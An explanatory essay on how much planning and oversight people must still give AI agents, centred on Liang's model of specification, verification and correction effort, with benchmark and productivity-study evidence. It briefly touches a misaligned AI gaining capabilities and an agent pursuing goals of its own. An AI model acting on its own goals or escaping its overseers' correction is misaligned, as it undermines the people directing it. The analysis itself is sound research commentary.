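# How much planning people must still do for AI agents

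## What directing an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many actions in a row, such as reading files, running code or searching the web, to complete a task. Software engineers were the first to use agents widely, and people now also use them to file expenses, analyse data and run experiments. Someone still has to direct the agent, which means choosing the goal, explaining it, answering questions along the way and correcting the agent when it goes wrong.

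An hour spent directing an agent produces far more finished work than it did two years ago, and people disagree about how much direction agents will eventually need. Some think a person will always have to spell out whatever the agent cannot guess. Others think certain decisions belong to people even if an agent could guess them perfectly. A third group thinks agents will learn direction like any other skill, in which case the human effort could fall close to zero.

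### How a session runs

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent handling receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the employer's system then rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it doesn't have the figure for the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

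Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a simple loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software sends the person's message to a language model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies, and everything from message to reply counts as one turn. The person then writes again. In Bolin's example, the agent reports that it has added a diagram, and the person answers that the diagram is missing the bike shed.

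A short prompt can set off many actions. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant code, read it, edit it, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, found that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to about ten actions, occasionally more than 100. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the person a choice between approaches (35% of cases). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

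Some sessions run without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes ways for a person to hand off progressively more of the routine. A developer can set a stopping condition, such as a web page reaching a performance score of 90 within five tries, and a second model checks it each time the agent tries to stop. A schedule or an incoming bug report can also start the work with nobody watching. O'Reilly's *Loop engineering* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that he no longer prompts Claude and instead writes the loops that do. Cherny is still directing the agent, but he does it earlier and once for many runs, so a count of prompts will miss it.

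### The parts of the work

Anthropic's study of coding sessions divides decisions into planning and execution. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions are about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. People made most of the planning decisions, and the agent made most of the execution decisions.

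A person conveys planning decisions through a specification, which is a statement of what they want, in any form the agent receives. It can be a single sentence, a long document, a set of tests or a file of standing rules that the agent reads at the start of every session. A task is underspecified if its instructions leave open something that matters to the person. Verification is checking afterward whether the result is what the person wanted. This is stricter than checking whether the result works, since software can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

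*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides human effort into four components: specification, verification, correction (fixing the agent's errors), and decomposition (cutting a big task into pieces the agent can manage). An agent could plausibly get much better at one of these while hardly improving at the others.

Delegation involves more than handing over a list of steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts the transfer of authority and responsibility as part of it. A person who delegates therefore has to choose which decisions to hand over. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, the agent shows its whole plan and changes nothing until the person has edited or approved it.

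### Three depths of delegation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses three sample requests to show how the company's employees take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. The requests also show how much a person can leave to an agent.

The first is "The export button isn't working, please fix it." The person has already found the problem, decided that it deserves attention, and settled what counts as done, since a working export button is easy to recognise. The agent has to find the fault and repair it, and one click is enough to check the result.

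The second is "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load." The person supplies a goal and the agent designs the approach. Anthropic describes a real case of about this depth, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days. The engineer didn't have to supply a method, but still had to decide that this was the problem to work on.

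A person who asks an agent "What should the team build next quarter?" is letting it choose the goal. The person still supplies the criteria for judging the answer, such as the team's purpose, its budget and whose complaints matter, and has to accept or reject the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than skilled people at choosing goals.

All three requests are under ten words long, so the length of a prompt is a poor guide to how much somebody has delegated.

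The share of the work that the agent does doesn't measure depth either. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of tasks in AI research from an independent research group, rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists and a human mostly drives. At 4, the AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. Repairing an export button with nobody looking would score 5 but still be at the shallowest of the three depths. Company-wide figures have the same limitation. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one such figure, but the percentage alone doesn't show who picked the problems.

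### A booking system for a clinic

Suppose the owner of a small physiotherapy clinic asks an agent to "build me an online booking system for the clinic." The agent faces hundreds of execution decisions that the owner will never hear about, such as which database to use. It also faces planning decisions about what the system should do. Here are ten of them.

| Decision | Can the agent guess it? |
|---|---|
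| 1. Patients pick a date from a calendar | Yes, dates need a calendar |
| 2. Two patients cannot book the same physiotherapist at the same time | Yes |
| 3. Patients get a confirmation with the time and address | Yes |
| 4. The booking page works on a phone | Yes |
| 5. Patients cannot see each other's appointments | Yes |
| 6. Which hours are open for booking | Yes, by looking at the clinic's website |
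| 7. Who may cancel without a fee | No |
| 8. Whether new patients may book online or must phone first | No |
| 9. How many slots to hold back each day for urgent cases | No |
| 10. Who gets a slot that opens up: the patient who has waited longest, or the one in most pain | No |

All ten are planning decisions, but the owner needs to tell the agent about only four. Row 6 is a borderline case. Anthropic's post on trustworthy agents separates gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, and an agent can look up opening hours.

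An agent's prior is what it expects the person to want before anyone has told it. Liang defines a task's "novelty" as the share of its decisions for which that prior is unreliable. On this list, the clinic's novelty is four in ten.

The line between yes and no is less clear than it looks in the table. Many businesses charge for late cancellation, so an agent that is told nothing about fees may well add a standard rule requiring 24 hours' notice. That may suit the owner, but if she has always waived the fee for long-standing patients, the finished system will show no obvious fault, and she may find out only when one of them gets a bill. Some rows are also easier to check than others. She can test row 2 in a minute by trying to double-book somebody, but only she can judge whether row 10 came out right. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a property of the task: when success is a matter of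 preference, as in designing a logo, a person has to judge the work repeatedly.

The marks in the table also depend on what the agent has seen. An agent that had read two years of the owner's emails to patients might work out the cancellation rule by itself, so a "no" applies only to a particular agent with particular information.

### Novel requests and novel solutions

How hard a row is to program is separate from whether the agent can guess it. Row 2 takes some care to program, because two patients may press the button in the same second, but the owner never has to mention it. Row 7 takes a line or two of code once she has explained it.

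A request is novel if the agent could not have guessed its content, whether or not it is hard to fulfil. Suppose a clinic owner wants patients of more than five years to cancel for free, and everyone else to pay half unless the local school has closed for snow. This request is novel because no agent would come up with that rule, even though any agent could program it.

A solution is novel if nobody has found it before, even if the question is well known. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The request fits on one line, and the result was new. Although mathematicians had had a proof on paper since the 1990s, nobody had put all of it into a form that a computer could check.

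Anthropic also tests each new model with the same request, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the raw figures. The later model needed no more explanation than the earlier one, but this kind of progress doesn't by itself help an agent know the clinic's cancellation rule.

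### Four meanings of "toward zero"

The claim that human effort is heading toward zero could refer to the effort a person spends per task, the effort per unit of output, the human share of planning decisions, or the total hours people spend directing agents. These quantities don't necessarily change together. The example below compares a hypothetical developer's work in two different years, with finished software features as the unit of output.

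| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 10 | 60 |
| Features per task | 1 | 2 |
| Human effort per task | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Human effort per feature | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Planning decisions made by the person, per task | 7 of 10 (70%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Total human hours per week | 20 | 30 |

Each task now takes the developer a quarter of the effort, but they hand over six times as many tasks, so their working week is 50% longer. Total hours rise whenever the number of tasks grows faster than the effort per task shrinks. The developer also makes 300 planning decisions a week instead of 70, even though they make a much smaller share of all such decisions.

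Someone who moves from handing over single screens to handing over whole systems may spend more effort per task but much less per feature. The human share of planning could also fall to zero while people still spend hours on the work, because somebody has to check the results.

Anthropic's account of its own engineers fits the right-hand column better than it fits the idea that agents leave people with less to do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review of that code has become a bottleneck, and employees have more ideas than the company has capacity to pursue. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have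 done that work without agents, so the time the engineer spent overseeing Claude was added to the hours people were already working.

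## The view that effort follows what the agent cannot guess

The clinic owner had to explain four decisions out of ten. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang argues that if she ordered a system twice as large, she would have to explain about eight. A better agent might reduce the four to two, but she would still have to explain four for the larger system. On this view, better agents reduce the direction that every project needs, but that direction still grows in proportion to the project's size.

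Programmers who use agents commonly find that they work faster, but that a job twice as big still takes about twice as much of their time. Liang turns this observation into a small mathematical model but doesn't present the model as a law of nature. Claude did much of the formal work and wrote the simulation code. Liang remarks that the human effort behind the paper grew in proportion to its complexity, though one paper isn't enough to establish a trend.

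### How the model adds up effort

Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. Each decision carries some intent, meaning information about what this particular person would count as correct. Liang measures intent in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The agent's prior already covers some of these answers, so the person only has to supply the rest:

H_spec = I(T) − M ≈ νE

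Here H_spec is specification effort, I(T) is the total intent in the task, and M is the part the agent can infer unaided. The novelty fraction, ν (nu), is the share of decisions the agent can't guess, which was 0.4 for the clinic. If a task consists of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the agent can infer 700 of the answers, ν is 0.3 and the person must supply the other 300.

Verification also grows with the task, because a bigger task produces more output and any serious check has to look at some fraction of it. Liang writes this cost as c_v per decision. A perfectly trustworthy agent would bring c_v to zero, but Liang argues that finding out how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to E as well. Correction costs c_c per decision, since an agent that makes small errors at a steady rate drifts further from what the person wanted the longer it runs. Decomposition gets a constant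 too, c_d, although Liang never derives it and leaves it out of the simulation. The four parts add up to

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

Each term is an amount of effort per decision, so doubling E doubles H. Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping" and puts more weight on a consequence. If all four constants are zero, the person only has to make the request, and the effort is the same for a small task as for a huge one. If any of them is above zero, effort grows in proportion to the task. Liang claims there is no intermediate case. Cutting ν from 0.3 to 0.03 would save nine-tenths of the explaining, but a task 100 times larger would still need 100 times as much of it.

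### The comparison with Amdahl's law

The model has the same form as a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 about splitting a program among many processors. If a share p of the program can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, N processors speed it up by a factor of

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

When 90% of a program can run in parallel, nine processors make it five times faster and 1,000 processors make it about 9.9 times faster. Adding processors can never make it more than ten times faster, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before. Liang replaces the processors with agents and the sequential share with the novelty fraction, ν. If ν is 0.1, adding agents can't speed up the work more than tenfold.

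Liang applies this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If insight makes up a tenth of scientific labour and AI takes over the rest, progress can speed up at most tenfold, so a century of it would take at least ten years, the slow end of Amodei's range.

Unlike Amdahl's sequential share, which stays the same whichever processors run the program, the novelty fraction depends on the agent as well as the task. It falls when the agent reads two years of the owner's emails. It also depends on what counts as a decision. The agent could not guess four of the clinic's ten planning decisions, which would limit the speedup to 2.5-fold. If the count also includes 390 execution decisions that the agent can handle alone, those four make up 1% of the total and the limit becomes 100-fold, although the owner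 still has to explain the same four decisions.

### The five assumptions

Liang lists the assumptions behind the model and says what would follow if each of them failed.

| Assumption | What follows if it fails, according to Liang |
|---|---|
| 1. Decisions are roughly independent, and each carries a similar amount of intent | One general instruction can settle many decisions at once, so effort might grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
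| 2. Every decision is either routine or novel, and a constant fraction are novel | An agent might guess some decisions correctly 70% of the time, which blurs the line but leaves effort proportional |
| 3. Verification means inspecting the output | Automated tests or formal proofs could make checking cost the same at any size |
| 4. The person already knows what they want | If intent forms during the work, the person has to stay involved throughout. An agent with goals of its own falls outside the model |
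| 5. The agent doesn't learn during the task | Effort could grow only with the logarithm of task size. Liang considers this the likeliest way for the framework to fail |

There is also an unlisted assumption that the person knows where the agent's guesses will go wrong. The clinic owner, who didn't expect the standard cancellation rule, can spell out everything, including much that the agent would have got right, or say little and fix the mistakes once patients complain. Either way, her effort exceeds νE. This counts in Liang's favour, since an unguessable decision takes more work than the model allows.

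### The simulation, worked by hand

Liang's simulation goes through a task one decision at a time. Each decision is novel with probability ν, and specifying a novel decision takes the person one unit of effort. The agent then attempts the decision, and its probability of success depends on whether the decision is novel or routine. If the agent fails, it catches its own mistake with probability r, and any mistake it misses takes the person two units to correct. Checking takes c_v units for every decision.

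Nobody needs a computer to find the average. Where p_novel and p_routine are the agent's chances of success, the effort per decision is

ν + c_v + 2(1 − r)[ν(1 − p_novel) + (1 − ν)(1 − p_routine)]

In the low-novelty case, a tenth of decisions are novel, so specification takes 0.10 units of effort per decision. Checking takes another 0.05. The agent fails at 70% of the novel decisions and 5% of the routine ones and catches none of its mistakes, so it leaves an average of 0.115 mistakes per decision. Correcting each mistake takes two units, which adds 0.23 and brings the total to 0.38. The same calculation for all four of Liang's configurations gives the following results.

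| Configuration | ν | Specification | Verification | Correction | Total | Liang's simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.377 |
| Medium novelty | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.841 |
| High novelty | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 | 1.990 |
| High capability | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.360 |

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and fitted a growth exponent to each of four configurations. The exponents lie between 0.999 and 1.004, where 1 means that effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The setup almost guaranteed this result, because every decision is a separate draw with the same average effort, so twice as many decisions take twice as much effort on average. Liang says that the simulations don't prove the model.

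The high-capability agent faces the same novelty fraction as the agent in the medium case, but it makes fewer mistakes, catches 80% of the ones it makes and needs less checking. Verification and correction together fall roughly ninefold, from 0.54 to about 0.06. The total falls only from 0.84 to 0.36, because specification stays at 0.30 and would stay there even if the agent made no mistakes and needed no checking. Specification therefore rises from about a third of the person's effort to five-sixths.

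As agents get better at carrying out instructions, telling them what people want becomes most of the work that remains. This holds for a single task of any size, even if effort isn't proportional to task size, as long as agents improve faster at execution than at guessing what people want.

Liang assumes that condition by holding ν at 0.3 while everything else improves. If the stronger agent also guessed better and halved ν to 0.15, the total would drop from 0.36 to 0.19. In another run, Liang varies the share of intent that the agent can infer, and effort per decision falls from 1.05 when the agent infers nothing to 0.06 when it infers 99%. Once an agent is reliable, knowing more about the person saves far more effort than further gains in reliability.

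### When the unguessable decisions stop multiplying

Effort grows in proportion to the task in this model because Liang uses the same ν, the share of decisions the agent cannot guess, for tasks of every size. Suppose instead that every task contains 100 unguessable decisions, whatever its size. Then ν is 10% at 1,000 decisions, 1% at 10,000, and 0.1% at 100,000, and the person gives 100 explanations each time. If automated tests check the work and the agent repairs its own mistakes, total effort also stops growing, although ν never reaches zero.

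In-between cases are possible too. If the number of decisions the agent cannot guess grew with the square root of the task's size, a task 100 times larger would need 10 times as much explaining. Liang's proof rules this out only because it treats ν as a constant.

Real tasks can grow by repetition or by variety. If the physiotherapy clinic opens branches in 50 towns, the booking system needs 50 sets of addresses, staff lists and opening hours, making it much bigger, but the rule about who may cancel for free is the same everywhere. If the owner instead adds payroll, insurance billing and stock control, each part has its own house rules, and the amount to explain grows roughly in proportion to the system. Two large tasks can therefore have the same E but need very different amounts of direction. Liang has no measurements of how ν changes with size in either case.

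One of Liang's demonstrations is supposed to show that even 1% novelty is enough to keep effort growing in proportion. It uses the formula

H = νE + (1 − ν) · 2 log₂E + 0.05E

The middle term is the effort of routine decisions, which grows very slowly, and the last term is verification. For 2,000 decisions with ν at 0.01, novelty contributes 20 units, routine decisions about 22 and verification 100. Removing the novelty lowers the total from about 142 to 122. With zero novelty, effort per decision levels off at 0.05 on this formula, although Liang describes it as falling toward zero. Total effort keeps growing mostly because of the assumption that somebody inspects a fixed share of the output.

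Liang concedes much of this. The paper's sharpest prediction, Liang writes, is the missing middle ground, which is also the prediction most likely to be wrong. Near the end, Liang says that the model "assumes more than derives" how effort grows. Liang also accepts that ν falls over time as agents learn what people usually want. The question left at the end of the paper is how fast ν falls, and for which tasks.

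### How often a person has to check

Liang's second argument for proportional effort comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and is about reliability. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets E steps in a row right with probability p^E. A 100-step task therefore succeeds 36.6% of the time if the agent is 99% reliable per step, but only 0.6% of the time at 95%. This means a person has to stop the agent at intervals and check its work. Liang sets the interval at log 0.8 / log p steps, rounded down, so that each stretch of work has at least an 80% chance of being free of errors.

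| Reliability per step | Steps between checks | Checks in a 5,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 1,250 |
| 99% | 22 | about 227 |
| 99.9% | 223 | about 22 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | about 2 |

Liang concludes from this that the frequency of checks "decreases only logarithmically with capability," but it falls much faster than that. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of checks about tenfold, and so does adding the next nine, because at these levels the interval between checks is roughly 0.22 divided by the error rate. Karpathy says each extra nine takes about the same amount of engineering work. If so, each time engineers put in that amount of work, they remove about nine-tenths of the remaining checks.

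Liang's companion model of drift has the same feature. It treats the agent's errors as random steps that carry it away from the intended path, so its distance from the path grows with the square root of the number of steps. Halving the typical error lets the agent run four times as long before somebody has to step in.

Liang is right that a task twice as long needs twice as many checks if the agent's reliability stays the same. But agents become more reliable while people give them longer tasks. If tasks become ten times longer and agents' error rate falls to a tenth of what it was over the same period, the number of checks per task doesn't change.

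METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, plots the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length was doubling every four months in the original version of the plot, which would mean a tenfold increase in a little over a year. Task length isn't the same as reliability per step, and METR found in its November 2026 update that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Still, the trend gives little reason to expect reliability to stay flat as tasks get longer.

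Checking less often doesn't reduce effort proportionally, though. Someone who checks after 223 steps has more to read than someone who checks after four, and a fifth of those stretches may still contain an error. The arithmetic also treats errors as independent, but an agent that has misunderstood the cancellation policy will get it wrong on the booking page, in the confirmation email and on the invoice, and more reliable coding won't correct the misunderstanding.

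### From novel requests to novel solutions

In parts of the paper, "novel" means that the agent can't find the answer rather than that it can't guess what the person wants.

This already happens in the simulation. The person spends one unit of effort explaining each novel decision, and the first three agents still fail at 70% of the explained decisions. That failure rate would be strange for the clinic's cancellation rule, which is easy to program. If agents carried out an explained decision as reliably as a routine one, the high-novelty total would be 0.95 instead of 1.99, and the medium total would be 0.45 instead of 0.84. Liang counts working without an agent as 1.0, so the assumption about reliability determines whether a person facing a highly novel task would do better to work alone.

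The change of meaning matters more when Liang turns to science and to AI that improves itself. Liang writes that inventing new AI architectures is work with ν close to 1, and that H now stands for the thinking "of the system itself or its human overseers." But H was defined as human effort, which excludes the system's own thinking. The paper's own definition also puts ν close to zero here, however hard the architecture is to find, because the request is easy to guess. A laboratory can ask in one sentence for an architecture that makes fewer errors with the same amount of computing. Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also hard work that began with a one-line request.

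Liang predicts that AI will be very good at exploiting existing knowledge and "mediocre at pushing the frontier," and takes some comfort from the idea that a misaligned AI couldn't quickly develop new capabilities. The equations about specification don't support either claim. Liang relies instead on a separate argument that discovery is sequential, because each insight depends on the one before. Even if that is true, it only limits how much running more agents in parallel can speed up the work. It doesn't show how many hours people must put in. Liang also grants that a system thinking 100 times faster than a researcher could get through a year of sequential insights in a few days.

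The same confusion affects what Liang writes about automatic checks. The text says that tests can't reduce ν, since knowing whether an output is correct doesn't tell anyone what the correct output is. Yet Liang's formula for effort per decision, where v runs from 0 (no automatic checking) to 1 (complete automatic checking), is

ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

With ν at 0.3, effort falls from 0.37 without automatic checks to 0.08 with complete ones, and most of the reduction comes from the term that was supposed to stay constant. That term can fall for some things and stay constant for others. An agent with a good set of tests can try one solution after another until something passes, which helps it find an answer nobody has found before. But it can't learn the clinic's cancellation rule from the tests unless the owner, or somebody who has asked her, has already written the rule into them.

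Liang agrees that human effort is constant for tasks with a complete objective and an automatic check, such as predicting protein structures or optimising chip designs. The remaining disagreement is over how many goals are like that. Liang thinks few are, mainly because people often discover what they want only when they see a draft.

### SWE-bench and SWE-EVO

Liang supports the model with evidence from 2024 and 2025, including a comparison of two coding benchmarks, and notes that coding agents have improved a lot since. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports, and an agent has to fix each bug so that hidden tests pass. Agents solved 65–75% of those problems, which Liang calls routine, but only 19–21% of the tasks in SWE-EVO, which Liang calls novel. Liang interprets the gap as showing what happens when ν rises.

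The tasks in *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) are unusually explicit, however. Each of the 48 tasks asks an agent to take a piece of software from one released version to the next, using the release notes and any linked discussion. This material averages about 2,390 words and sometimes exceeds 22,000. The reference solutions change 21 files on average. When Le and colleagues withheld the linked discussion and left only the release notes, scores dropped modestly. If unguessable intent were the main obstacle, removing that much explanation should have lowered scores more.

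Task size explains the results better than what the agent cannot guess. The tasks that no model solved combined nearly 15 separate code changes on average, while the easiest group combined fewer than two. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single bug report, and 22.9% on SWE-EVO, where one task can bundle many changes. Another model attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to misread requirements, although nobody has yet checked its labels against human judgment. Even if those labels are right, misreading the notes is a different failure from being unable to guess what they leave out.

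The scores are rough. With only 48 tasks, one more success adds about two percentage points. Le and colleagues give 25% as the best result in a later revision, but their table lists GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, at 39.6% with one of the two agent programs they tried.

SWE-bench Verified has fared worse. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, but its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a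 name missing from the description.

An agent can't work out an arbitrary function name through programming skill, but it may remember the name from training. OpenAI found that leading models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and that they did better on problems they had seen. On one such problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't spell out, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had added it. This illustrates Liang's idea, since nobody had to supply the missing detail when the agent already knew it. The example comes from the benchmark that Liang used to represent routine work, while the supposedly novel benchmark had thousands of words of instructions.

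In March 2026, a summary in METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July after finding almost 30% of its tests broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

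### DORA and the review bottleneck

Liang also cites DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. Its 2024 survey covered about 39,000 professionals, and 75% of them said AI made them more productive. Yet each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less software delivered and 7.2% less stability. In 2025, the analytics company Faros AI found a similar gap in records from more than 10,000 developers, who wrote more code while their companies delivered software no faster. Liang takes the DORA result to mean that AI raised the rate of output without raising the reliability of each step. These findings are correlations, so they can't establish the cause of the poor delivery.

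Later studies have also found that gains in coding don't fully carry over into finished software. A study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* found that developers with AI tools write much more code than those without, but don't release as much new software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times, which makes it easier to separate the tools' effects from other trends. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

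This sits awkwardly with the simulated high-capability agent, for which verification is only about 6% of the person's effort. In these firms, verification grew as agents produced more code. Liang's model of teams comes closer to what Chen and Stratton saw. In it, n people finish a task in time

T = cE/n + βn + γnτ

where c is the effort per decision, β is the cost of coordinating with each colleague, and γτ is the cost of fitting in each colleague's output, which rises with the output per person, τ. For a task of 5,000 decisions, Liang's figures put the fastest team at 100 people without AI and about 18 people with agents that multiply each person's output by ten. The smaller team finishes in 55 units of time instead of 100. Total working time falls tenfold, but elapsed time doesn't even halve, because everyone has more of everyone else's work to absorb.

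### METR's developer trial and its follow-up

Liang's best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them 20% faster.

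Liang attributes the slowdown to a high ν. The developers knew a lot about their projects that the AI didn't, so explaining and checking took more time than the AI saved. That is plausible, but METR didn't measure how much the AI could guess, and tools that were unreliable on large codebases would have produced the same slowdown.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why METR's attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools from August 2025 didn't work well. The new study had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out AI having no effect on the time taken.

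Both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, since they worked on other things while they waited. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites the follow-up as a sign that the value of AI depends on ν, but developers had held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and METR recorded nothing about how guessable those tasks were. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis of the same data, finds speedups from 5% to 25% depending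 on the context.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

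METR has since tried a design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), METR asked every participant to speed up a script for further training an AI model. It randomly assigned them either Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

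That is a direct measurement of human effort falling as agents improve, which both Liang's model and its critics would predict. It doesn't show how effort grows with the size of a task, because there was only one task. The goal was easy to convey, since anyone can ask for a faster script in a sentence, yet participants still put hours of active work into reaching it. Those hours are hard to explain with a model in which people's effort goes mainly into stating what they want.

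## The view that people must decide, however able the agent

In Liang's model, the clinic owner would have little to do beyond making the request if an agent could guess everything she wants. Other writers think she would still have real work to do. Some argue that an instruction complete enough to determine the result would be as long as the result. Others argue that people find out what they want only as the work progresses, or that a person has to answer for whatever the agent produces. These three arguments don't depend on one another.

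### When a specification is as long as the program

In the blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code, or into English so rigid that it might as well be code. Some people expect engineers to become managers who write specifications and leave the coding to agents. Gonzalez thinks this wouldn't save effort, because describing a program that precisely is no less work than writing it.

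Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI tool that hands out jobs to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification along with the program and invited people to have an agent build their own version from it. The specification lists database fields and includes passages of near-code, as well as a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed job, starting at 10 seconds and doubling after each further failure, up to five minutes. The specification is a sixth as long as the program. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, its version still made no progress on a test job that asked for an empty code repository. Adding more detail to the specification might help, but Gonzalez compares doing so to the Borges story about a map that grew as large as the empire it showed.

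One failed build is weak evidence, because Gonzalez doesn't establish whether the specification left something out or Claude mishandled adequate instructions, a problem that a better agent would solve. The post also mentions that YAML, a common data format, has a very detailed specification and its own set of tests, yet most programs that read it still don't follow the specification completely. That is a good reason to doubt that detail guarantees a correct program, but it doesn't show how much detail a person has to write.

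The argument works best if "the result" means one exact program, because then somebody has to settle every choice that the agent might have made differently. But hardly anyone needs one exact program. For example, doubling the wait after each failure is standard practice, and a competent programmer told only to retry failed jobs sensibly would probably write something just as good. A specification only has to rule out programs that the agent might build and the person would reject.

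The difference can be large. In bits, the shortest instruction that will do is roughly

−log₂ P

where P is the chance that the agent would have produced an acceptable result without it. Take the clinic's booking system, with ten planning decisions and 390 execution decisions. Suppose the agent could settle each execution decision in four equally likely ways, all of them fine with the owner. Fixing one exact program would take two bits for each, or 780 bits. The owner doesn't need any of those. She needs the four planning decisions that the agent can't guess, and if the agent has a one-in-eight chance of getting each of them right, they take three bits each, or 12 in total.

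She might write that anyone who has been a patient for more than five years can cancel for free, that new patients must phone first, that each physiotherapist keeps two slots a day for urgent cases, and that any slot that opens up goes to whoever is in the most pain.

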